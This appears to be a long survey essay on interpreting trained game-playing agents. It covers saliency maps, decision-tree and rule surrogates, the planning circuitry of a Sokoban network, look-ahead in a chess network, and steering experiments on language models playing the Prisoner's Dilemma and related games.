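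A feature-importance map can show that an input mattered without showing how the network used it. For example, suppose one player copies its partner's last move and another does the opposite. Their maps are identical, because the partner's last move is the only input that influences either player, and changing it reverses both players' actions. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) criticizes feature-importance methods in multi-agent learning generally for this limitation.

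The best-known test of such maps is an older study of single agents, *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). It collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing agents. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then ran their own experiments. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a popular claim is that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map was bright around the tunnel. But when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, that brightness changed markedly depending on where the tunnel was. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the brightness should have stayed about the same.

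In the maze game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score throughout. The researchers altered the display in four ways, for instance by freezing the score or replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the maps barely changed. They had correctly marked the score as important, but no one could have used them to predict what would happen when the displayed score changed.

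Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them, which still seems right. To test a hypothesis, they propose changing the game itself and comparing the results with what the hypothesis predicts. They warn that repeated changes would not work well for agents with memory, which include those that Weis and colleagues trained for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

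### Networks with named concepts

Another approach is to build a readable part into the network before training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) does this with concept bottleneck policies, which first estimate quantities named by the designer, such as a teammate's orientation, and then choose an action from those estimates. An experimenter can overwrite an estimate during play and observe the effect.

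Overwriting agents' estimates about their teammates hurts teams that coordinate much more than teams whose members merely act side by side, and Grupen used this difference to tell the two apart. In a game of capture the flag, one agent on the red team did worse only when Grupen overwrote its estimates of the opposing attacker and of its own flag, which identified it as a defender. The other red agent depended on its estimates of both opponents and both flags, and turned out to be the attacker.

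This is better evidence than any summary of behaviour, because the experiment changes a quantity inside the policy while the game stays the same. The experiment resembles the interventions used to test causal abstraction, except that the designer decides in advance where each variable is instead of having to search for it.

However, the designer must also know in advance which concepts will matter. If "how likely my partner is to retaliate" is not on the list, no experiment on the bottleneck will reveal it directly. The estimates can also carry information that their names do not suggest. For example, a network might output a distance of 2.01 or 2.02 depending on something unrelated to distance. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it would make an experiment on "distance" misleading. An ordinary neural network also usually still computes the action from the estimates.

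### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, with an action at the end of each branch. A person can follow a small one by hand. Trees are hard to train well from scratch, so many researchers first train a neural policy and then fit a tree to it.

VIPER, a 2018 method for single agents, does this in rounds. A tree that has only seen the network's own games will make mistakes and get into situations the network never faced. VIPER therefore lets the current tree play, asks the network what it would have done in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data, and fits a new tree. It samples each situation $s$ more or less often according to

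$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total reward the network expects if it plays on from $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first. If all actions lead to the same total, the weight is zero. This makes sense if we want a tree that plays well, but it also means that the tree has least reason to copy the network where mistakes are cheap.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to teams. The simpler version, IVIPER, fits a tree to each agent separately while the other agents keep their networks. The full version, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together and drops training examples on which too few of the other agents' trees would act correctly.

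The difference is clearest in a game where two defenders must cover two targets, only one of which the adversary wants to find. The IVIPER trees for both defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target, so the defenders tended to neglect the other one and could give the real one away. Defenders using the MAVIPER trees usually divided the targets between them. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER defenders succeeded 33 per cent of the time and MAVIPER defenders about 77 per cent.

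Milani and colleagues limited the trees to six questions per decision, which allows up to 64 branches. When one agent used such a tree and the rest kept their networks, performance was at least 75 per cent of the original in most settings and over 90 per cent in some. The games were small, with three or four agents and 25 time steps.

These percentages measure a tree's performance relative to its network's, not how often the two choose the same action. Milani and colleagues point out that a tree can therefore score above 100 per cent. They chose this measure because they intend people to use the trees in place of the networks. When a tree replaces its network, the tree is the policy, and reading it gives a true trace of every move. If the network stays in use, the tree is only a surrogate, and its score is little evidence of whether it is faithful to the network.

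Later methods involve a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. MoËT combines several trees, each for a different region of the game. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a version of MoËT matches the network more closely than VIPER and earns more reward. Milani and colleagues thought the improvement too small to justify a policy that is harder to read. Multi-agent learning has had fewer methods, and *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* names only IVIPER and MAVIPER as earlier methods of this type.

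### Logical rules

Rules can be easier to read than trees because they can use terms such as "shelf" and "goal". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from records of what trained agents did. Under one rule from a simulated warehouse, the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one square to the north. Under another, it turns right if it is carrying a wanted shelf and a delivery point is to the east.

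These rules look sensible, but they account for only a minority of the robots' actions. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules implied the action that the robot actually took, and this share rose from about 8 per cent early in training to a peak of almost 30 per cent. It was generally lower in larger warehouses, although the rules for loading shelves still worked well there. The robots' turns were hard to capture in rules, partly because different sequences of turns can have the same result.

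Even this measure can overstate how well the rules match the robot's behaviour, because it counts how many of the robot's actions the rules imply but does not penalise them for also implying other actions. A set of rules that implied every action in every situation would score 100 per cent. The learning procedure discourages such rules, but the score alone does not show whether it succeeded.

Veronese and colleagues also use the rules to compare agents. In a game with two defenders and one adversary, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as a defender's rules differed from the adversary's. The researchers suggest that the defenders had learned complementary roles, perhaps with each covering a different landmark. This is plausible, but the rules could also differ because they fit two similar networks imperfectly.

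Adding more rules can improve a poor fit, but it makes them harder to read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, give an example from Seaquest, a single-player game in which a submarine rescues divers. An earlier system, NUDGE, needs 16 rules for individual movements, with 46 conditions, and makes an average of nearly 24 checks per decision. Each check is simple, but few people could follow the whole procedure in their heads.

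Emunds and colleagues' own system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between skills such as surfacing, fighting and rescuing divers. In the game Seaquest, for example, the submarine surfaces if its oxygen is low or it has collected all the divers. NEXUS needs only two to four rules and about three checks per decision, and its agent plays Seaquest at least as well as the neural agents they compared it with. But each skill is itself a neural network, so, as they acknowledge, the rules explain why the agent selects a skill, not how it carries the skill out. They have not yet tested whether the rules help people understand the agents better.

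NEXUS puts the part of the policy that is easy to describe into rules and leaves the rest in the networks, so the policy as a whole is no simpler. This may suit someone who wants to know why the submarine went up, but it is little help if the submarine keeps hitting things on the way.

### Should the policy be readable in the first place?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. Rudin reasoned that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, we could use the explanation instead. Rudin also denied that readable models are generally less accurate, citing a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts.

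The tank timetable fits this argument. It wins about as often as the networks, so we could use it instead of them in that one task.

Poupart and colleagues object that readable models do not scale well. They argue that designing a policy to be readable often lowers its performance, and that a rigid design can miss behaviour that emerges only when agents interact. Extracting a readable model afterwards takes a lot of computation, and methods like VIPER struggle when one decision tree has to cover everything a complex network does. They prefer to study trained networks directly, with methods such as probes, steering and circuit tracing.

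The results above partly support this objection. MAVIPER's trees lost up to a quarter of the original performance even in small games, and NEXUS avoided such losses by leaving most of the work to networks. But these results don't show that direct methods will succeed where trees fail. Poupart and colleagues present many of their multi-agent applications as directions for research. They also acknowledge that nobody has a correct explanation to compare the results with, and that direct methods have produced convincing but misleading results.

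In a game as small as the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, Rudin's advice looks practical. A programmer could write a program that infers its partner's strategy and plays the best reply, with every step readable, and anyone who only needed a good player could use it instead of the networks that Weis and colleagues trained. But studying the program would not show us what those networks compute, or why training them together led to cooperation.

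### Understanding, performance and faithfulness

*From Individual Decisions to Team Emergence*, a survey of explainable cooperative learning, lists evaluation standards among the field's main challenges. Setting standards is hard partly because researchers call an explanation "good" for at least three different reasons: it helps people understand the agent better, a surrogate scores well, or the account matches how the network works.

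Networks A and B from the interchange tests both cooperate unless the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. A tree for their policy needs only two questions, whether the partner cooperated in the last round and, if not, whether it cooperated in the round before. The agent cooperates if either answer is yes. Anyone who reads this tree can predict every move, so it would get a perfect score in a user study of prediction. The tree also matches both networks' actions after every possible history, so it would get a perfect score as a surrogate.

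Yet the tree suggests a reasonable description of A, which stores both moves, and a wrong description of B, which does not store both. Adding participants or test games could not reveal the mistake.

A printout of every multiplication in the network is perfectly faithful but hardly helps anyone predict the agent. Users can also understand more without being more satisfied. In the first study by Boggess and colleagues, participants answered more questions correctly but gave nearly the same ratings.

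Surrogate scores need particular care in multi-agent settings because they depend on the partner. Suppose "always cooperate" is the surrogate for tit-for-tat. If the partner also plays tit-for-tat, the surrogate makes the same move as the original policy in every round and earns the same reward. If the partner always defects, the surrogate matches the original policy only in the first round, which is 1 per cent of a 100-round game.

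Close agreement also does not guarantee similar rewards. If a surrogate for tit-for-tat gets one response in a hundred wrong, by defecting early in a game against a real tit-for-tat player, the alternating defections described earlier follow. Each player then averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3, a loss of about a sixth.

The timetable's win rate therefore doesn't measure how many moves match, and even a perfect count of matching moves would not replace examining the network. Boggess, Wai, Milani, Veronese and their colleagues worked from what the trained agents did or would have done, and did not compare their accounts with the networks' activations. Grupen came closer by building in a bottleneck of quantities that an experimenter can change. In a network trained without such a bottleneck, researchers have to find the relevant quantities and then trace how they lead to the action.

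## How far has a trained policy been traced from observation to action?

The fullest trace of a trained policy is probably of the network mentioned earlier that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with no partner or opponent. The case is relevant to multi-agent learners because it also began with a high-level account based only on behaviour. Researchers watched the network play and concluded that it plans. Others then checked this inside the network and got much further than anyone has with an agent that infers its partner's strategy.

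In Sokoban, the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

### Signs of planning

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this type of network in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it only on reward, without a model of the game or a search procedure. They called their approach "behaviourist" because they judged planning by what an agent can do rather than by what happens inside it. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data, and improve when given more time. Their network solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56 and 84 per cent. Their network also solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

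Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six extra steps of this kind raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The agent also often walked in circles at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Giving it six steps to compute before moving removed about three quarters of this early circling. The circling therefore seems to have been a way of gaining time, which the network probably uses for useful computation.

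All of this behaviour could come from planning, but it might also come from a large collection of learned habits. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore set three conditions for planning that concern the agent's internals. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

Probes trained on the network's activations at each square of the board predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had apparently computed much of this information itself. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and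 became more accurate when the agent had time to compute.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on these plans by building levels with a short route, which it normally takes, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route and its direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of tests and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of tests, respectively.

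This is good evidence that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a plan first followed a blocked route and then changed. Bush and colleagues described the process as resembling a search from both ends, but could not identify which parts of the network carried it out.

### Path channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts in the network released with the 2024 study. The network has three layers of 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times.

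The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means a box on that square will be pushed right at some point. They call the channels that hold such routes path channels.

| Group | What its activations show | Channels | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | where a box will be pushed in one direction | 20 | 86.3% |
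| Agent movement | where the agent will move in one direction | 10 | 53.2% |
| Combined path | routes in two or more directions | 29 | |
| Grid next action | the next move, at the agent's square | 4 | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | the next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7% |
| Entity | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 | |
| No label | no pattern that the researchers could find | 21 | |

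In each intervention, the researchers changed the activations according to the channels' labels and checked whether this changed the agent's next action. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the tests included moments when it was pushing one.

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. To test whether the network relies on them, the researchers erased the information these channels carried from one step to the next, but let the network recompute their values from the latest picture. This cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

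These tests also avoid the problem of overly flexible maps, because the map here consists of reading one channel, shifted by at most two squares in each direction.

### How the network builds and uses a plan

The network updates its channels with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel between two channels determines how activation at one square of the first changes nearby squares of the second. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could approximate each new activation $h$ as

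$$h \approx o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, and $i$, $j$ and $o$ are gates. Each gate sums the results of applying kernels to the picture, to another layer, and to the same layer a moment earlier. $i$ and $o$ lie between −1 and 1, so a channel can hold negative numbers. The gate $j$ lies between 0 and 1, so it can shut off part of the input. The approximation leaves out the full network's memory term, and replacing that term with its average reduced performance by about 21 per cent.

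Suppose a box is in column 1 of a row and its target is in column 5. The agent has to push the box right from columns 1, 2, 3 and 4. This simplified trace shows how the network gets from the picture to the first push.

The path starts when kernels that respond to the colours of boxes and targets activate the box-right channel at the box (column 1) and just before the target (column 4).

A forward kernel extends the path by copying activation one square to the right, from column 1 to column 2, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left, from column 4 to column 3, so the two pieces meet. If the target were in another row, "turn" kernels would pass the activation from the box-right channel to the box-up or box-down channel. The turn kernels are weaker than the straight ones, so a path normally turns only when it cannot continue straight.

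On their own, the same kernels would also extend the path past the target and to the wrong side of the box. The picture and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at those squares. Walls have negative values too.

When a path runs into a wall, the kernels that work in the opposite direction prune it by carrying the wall's negative value back along it. Backward kernels prune paths that grew forward from a box, and forward kernels prune paths that grew backward from a target. In one large level, a path growing backward from the target went straight on at a fork, turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value travelled back to the fork, the path faded, and a new one grew along the other branch until it met the path growing from the box. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network drew its path through the wall.

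If a box could go either right or down, both paths may appear at first. The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so the stronger soon shuts off the weaker. When the kernels between the two channels were set to zero, both paths stayed active. Long-term channels don't compete in this way, so they can store a later push from a square that another box has to cross first, and pass it to a short-term channel once that box has gone.

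The agent has to stand on the correct side of a box to push it, so one agent-down channel, for example, copies a box-down channel shifted one square up. Other kernels connect the agent to the box the same way they connect the box to its target. The grid-next-action channels pick out the part of the resulting route at the agent's current square, the pooled channels spread it over the whole board, and the final layers turn it into a move.

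Each step except the first and last involves a recognisable element of a search, whether possible continuations, dead ends, or a choice between alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a separate estimate of how good each plan was, failed to find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing plans. There may be no such estimate to find, because in this mechanism the activations that mark a path also determine whether it wins.

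### What the trace predicts

An account of the mechanism should also predict what the agent will do in unfamiliar situations. The agent's network extends paths about one square at a time and usually chooses the first to connect. Shorter paths usually connect first, so someone watching the agent might say that it prefers the shortest route. Taufeeque and colleagues separated the two explanations by writing two unfinished paths into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares from completion. The network completed both and chose the longer. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

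This difference is small and would rarely show in normal play. But people often say things like "it prefers the shortest route" about trained agents, and here that summarises the behaviour well while getting its cause wrong.

The network was trained only on 10 by 10 levels, and on much larger ones its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. A second prediction is that strengthening the kernels should help if they were extending the paths too weakly. With stronger kernels, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level that it had failed before. The researchers multiplied the kernels by 1.4 according to the paper's main text, but by 1.2 according to its detailed account, where a factor of 1.4 leaves the plan stuck in a loop. They scaled all the kernels that update the memory, including many that do not extend paths, so the improvement cannot be credited specifically to stronger path extension. The original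 read-out accepts only 10 by 10 grids, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a probe that agrees with it on about 78 per cent of moves.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from related Sokoban networks that each layer can extend a path by only about a square at a time. A four-layer network had more complete plans at first than a two-layer network, but the two-layer network caught up within a few steps.

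### What remains untraced

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial, and some of the gaps are large enough to prevent a complete trace of a game. They cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, although its switches save steps. Sometimes a tiny change, such as moving the agent by one square, also makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason.

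The labels are also less exact than the table suggests. The researchers tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from the contents of the board and the agent's later actions. The average correlation between reconstructed and real activations was 0.66 for box-movement channels, 0.48 for combined-path channels, and 0.40 for unlabeled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because such a simple reconstruction cannot capture plans that the network evaluated and discarded. Even so, combined-path channels make up almost half of the path channels, and their average correlation is only slightly higher than that of the unlabeled channels.

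The kernels have a similar problem. Their average shows the clean forward and backward patterns described above, but most individual kernels differ from it, many because the pattern is shifted or has an extra square or two. The pruning account also held up better for long-term channels than for short-term ones. Removing the negative value next to a fading path preserved the path in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term channels. The researchers attribute the difference to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, which is a reasonable explanation, but they did not test it.

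The main features seem to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks of the same design and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them, and clear competition between directions in most. They did not analyse other designs, which may have learned to plan differently.

Several features of this case made the trace possible. Each channel is a map of the board, so researchers can compare an activation's location with the game. Each kernel works the same way at every square, so an explanation of its effect at one square applies to all of them. The network also does only one task, in a world that changes only when the agent moves. The networks of Weis and colleagues have far fewer parameters but lack these advantages. Their 128 memory units do not correspond to places, and they would need to represent a partner's strategy, which has no location on a board.

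### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is closer to the multi-agent case, since a good move depends on what the opponent will do. Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a separate search program, but the network can also produce a move without search, in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, roughly 85 times as many as the Sokoban network.

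Like the Sokoban network, it keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In a typical example, the player sacrifices a knight, the opponent captures it, and the player's rook gives checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move.

The researchers ran interchange interventions, replacing the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position that called for a different move. The square where the third move would end was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential of the ordinary squares had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

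They also found an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, that moves information from the third move's square to the first's. The head has 4,096 connections. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero was enough to lower the correct move's probability from, for example, 50 per cent to 18. A probe predicted where the third move would end with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

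Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this to the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh is weak. Cruz also examined positions with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting squares that belonged to one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it considered both. But the results varied greatly with the type of position. For example, the attention head that stood out in sacrifices mattered much less when the opponent replied on a different square. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or has learned very sophisticated patterns.

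Researchers understand least about how the network handles the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the square of the opponent's reply, and suggest that the reply may have been obvious in most of their puzzles. Cruz found signs that the network has information about the opponent's second and fourth moves, but no significant direct effect of that information on its choice. So even in a two-player game, researchers have better evidence that the network represents its own future moves than that it uses a prediction of the other player's.

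### When the network finds the move and does not play it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found another difficulty when they worked out which move the same chess network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzle positions in which a middle layer had the correct move, sometimes leading to a quick checkmate, but the last layers replaced it with a worse one.

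Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on these positions and found much the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects, so the network's mistakes did not come from a failure to look ahead. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in about two thirds of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. A separate output of the network, which estimates who will win, favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of cases.

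Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a general preference for safe play, which suits most positions but not these puzzles. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. This supports their explanation, but the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles in another set that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from removing whatever had overridden the correct move. The researchers acknowledge that they have not traced how the network implements the preference.

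This is a serious complication for explaining an agent's actions, because "It looks ahead" was true of the network in these positions but would have led someone to predict the wrong move. In the Sokoban network, researchers traced the plan to the next-action channels and could control the action there almost every time. In the chess network, researchers have found some of the information about future moves and one of the routes it travels. Jenner and colleagues say they do not have a good understanding of the exact algorithms, and neither follow-up fully traces how a position leads to a move.

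Even a full trace would leave out much of what multi-agent researchers want to know. Jenner et al. and Cruz used a version of the network that takes only the current position as input. It may represent a strong reply, but it cannot infer from earlier moves that an opponent is careless or likes to attack, the kind of inference people attribute to agents in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

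## What has been found inside language models that play games with other agents?

Unlike the chess network, a language model can take in a record of the other player's earlier moves. Researchers describe a game in the prompt, list the rounds so far and ask for the next action. If the model adjusts to its partner, it does so through in-context learning. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) examined the activations of models prompted this way. They started from a difference in behaviour that seems to need a strategic explanation.

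### Cooperation that looks strategic

Four open models played 50-round games against copies of themselves: versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. The prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, gave the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium. When asked for a one-word answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round of every run, while the 8-billion model cooperated in about one round out of 50.

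An observer might say that the larger models understand that cooperation is beneficial when a game is repeated, while the small model considers only a single round and picks the action that is better whatever the other player does. This explanation fits all the results so far, but it is also a claim about how the models arrive at their answers.

### Reading an answer before it is finished

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each word or word fragment in its input. Each layer reads these lists and adds to their values. After the last layer, the model turns the list for the last word or fragment into a probability for every possible next one.

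The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that final step to the list after a middle layer. It gives the answer the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for LLM Agents* (2026), a textbook chapter, teaches it as a way to see how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues did much the same when they worked out which move the chess network would play after each layer.

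Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They averaged the results over 50 prompts, each with a made-up history of 5 to 24 rounds of mutual defection. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

| Layer | Reading |
|---|---|
| 0–23 | defection more likely than cooperation |
| 24–29 | cooperation rises steeply |
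| 30 | cooperation at 0.952 |
| 31 (last) | cooperation at 0.393 |

One layer before the end, the model that defects appears almost certain to cooperate, which its play alone could not reveal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override and the last step a correction. The larger Llama model's value also rises late, to 0.970, but ends at 0.821. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's value drops to 0.131 in the middle layers, jumps to 0.970 and ends at 0.589.

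These readings need some caution because middle layers may not store information in the form that the final step requires. A variant called the tuned lens reduces this problem by learning a separate translation for each layer. The prompts also differed from those in the one-word games by asking the model to think step by step and leaving out the chat formatting. In the sample outputs, the 8-billion-parameter model continued with "Please respond with your answer", so the lens was comparing two words that the model was not about to write.

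The paper also claims that the final readings rank the three models by how much they cooperate when they reason step by step, but its own results contradict this. The larger Llama model had the highest final reading but scored 0.00 when it reasoned, on a scale where 0 means mutual defection and 2 means full cooperation. The paper mistakenly describes this score as full cooperation. The readings fit the one-word games better, since only the 8-billion-parameter model has a final reading below one half and only that model defects.

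### Changing the words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated when asked for a one-word answer.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
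| Actions called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

A player that cooperates for strategic reasons should keep cooperating when the actions are renamed, because the incentives are the same. But in six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the larger models cooperated only between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Their cooperation therefore seems to depend more on an option being called "Cooperate" than on the long-run benefits of cooperating.

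With neutral labels, the models still did not reliably play close to an equilibrium. Across 48 random games of various kinds, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model came close to one in 42 per cent of games, and the larger Llama model in none.

The strongest evidence here comes from changing the wording, a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. The lens also shows that the late rise depends on the same words, even in the 8-billion-parameter model, whose play in the named game shows no sign of it. With Circle and Square, that model's reading instead peaks at layer 8 and then declines to 0.150.

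But the account doesn't fully explain the 8-billion-parameter model's behaviour. When the researchers removed the game's name and had the model always give its most likely answer, its cooperation rose from 2 to 100 per cent. Its lens readings hardly changed and the correction in the last layer remained, so that correction can't explain why the model defects in the named game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that its defection depends on recognising the game, but they have not found where in the network this happens.

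### One defector in a pair

When two different larger models played each other in the one-word games, they always cooperated. When either of them played the 8-billion-parameter model, both players defected in almost every round. Judging by the paper's distance measure, the larger model cooperated in only about two or three of the 50 rounds.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion and say that one such agent can make cooperation collapse in a mixed population. They tested only pairs, so their claim about larger groups is a prediction. Step-by-step reasoning weakened the effect.

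The larger models saw "Cooperate" in these games too, yet they stopped cooperating once their partner had defected, which complicates the account based on words. A rule like tit-for-tat that applies only when the actions have familiar names would fit both results. The lens was not used on these games, so we don't know how the words and the partner's moves together affect the models' choices.

### Heads and directions

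To locate the override, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos zeroed the outputs of the five attention heads that attend most to the opponent's past moves. Zeroing any one of these heads changed the probability of cooperation by at most 0.072, and zeroing all five together changed it by 0.041. To check that the method worked, they also zeroed all 32 heads in layer 10, which changed the probability by 0.220.

They conclude that the override is distributed across the network. This may be right, but the experiment mainly rules out these five of the model's 1,024 heads, and the heads that read the opponent's moves may not be the ones that respond to the word "Cooperate".

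Steering worked much better. The researchers had earlier obtained a direction by comparing layer-22 activations on contrasting prompts. Adding it at three layers raised cooperation from 0.393 to 0.821, though the model's text was already deteriorating at that strength. Subtracting half as much lowered cooperation to 0.005.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tried clamping, which fixes how much of the activation lies along the direction, at one position in layer 22. As they raised this amount from −30 to 30 in twenty steps, cooperation increased every time, from 0.000 to 0.925, and the text stayed fluent. They call this the "causal core" of the paper.

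Their own controls make the main result less convincing, because the method did not reproduce the direction that result depends on. When they extracted the direction again from three new sets of prompts, the results were nearly identical to one another but almost perpendicular to the original. Clamping these new directions at 30 gave cooperation probabilities of only 0.08 to 0.51.

Random directions are a bigger problem because they can also change cooperation by a large amount. Changing the clamp from −30 to 30 took cooperation from 0.79 to 0.11 for one of the three random directions and from 0.86 to 0.04 for another. The paper dismisses these effects as erratic and inconsistent in sign, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The original direction does have a somewhat larger effect and a smooth curve.

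It is also doubtful that the direction represents cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can safely hunt a hare alone. Adding the "cooperative" direction made the model more likely to hunt the hare.

### Steering generosity and personality

Other studies have steered models towards traits such as altruism. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) averaged the difference between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations during altruistic and selfish answers to moral dilemmas, then added the result to its activations while it played. In the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of $100 to give to another, the model's average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. Steering it towards selfishness had weak and uneven effects, and strong steering in that direction even increased some gifts.

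In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered a 12-billion-parameter model to be more agreeable. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the penalty is years in prison, steering reduced the total years served by two such agents by 60 per cent. But against an opponent that always defected, the steered model cooperated in a median of 44 per cent of rounds, up from zero.

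Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for smaller components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. People can recognise many of these features. The researchers switched one word in the prompt between "generous" and "selfish" and selected 2,048 features that responded consistently to the change.

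They then copied feature values from the selfish prompt into the generous one. Copying the values for a group of features that are more active on reasoning tasks than on simpler judgements lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equal number of features chosen at random from the rest of the selection.

A steering direction built from the selected features also worked in other games. In the Trust Game, where one player invests money that the other may share, it raised the average investment from 16.4 to 43.2 per cent of the player's funds. It barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply produce larger numbers. These results are good evidence that several kinds of generous choice have some of the same causes inside the model.

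### Does control amount to explanation?

According to Woodward's theory, a direction that reliably changes the model's choice is a cause of that choice, and knowing a cause is part of an explanation. A step-by-step trace would also show how the prompt determines the activation's value along that direction and how later layers turn that value into an action. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully know how their features interact with one another or with the rest of the model.

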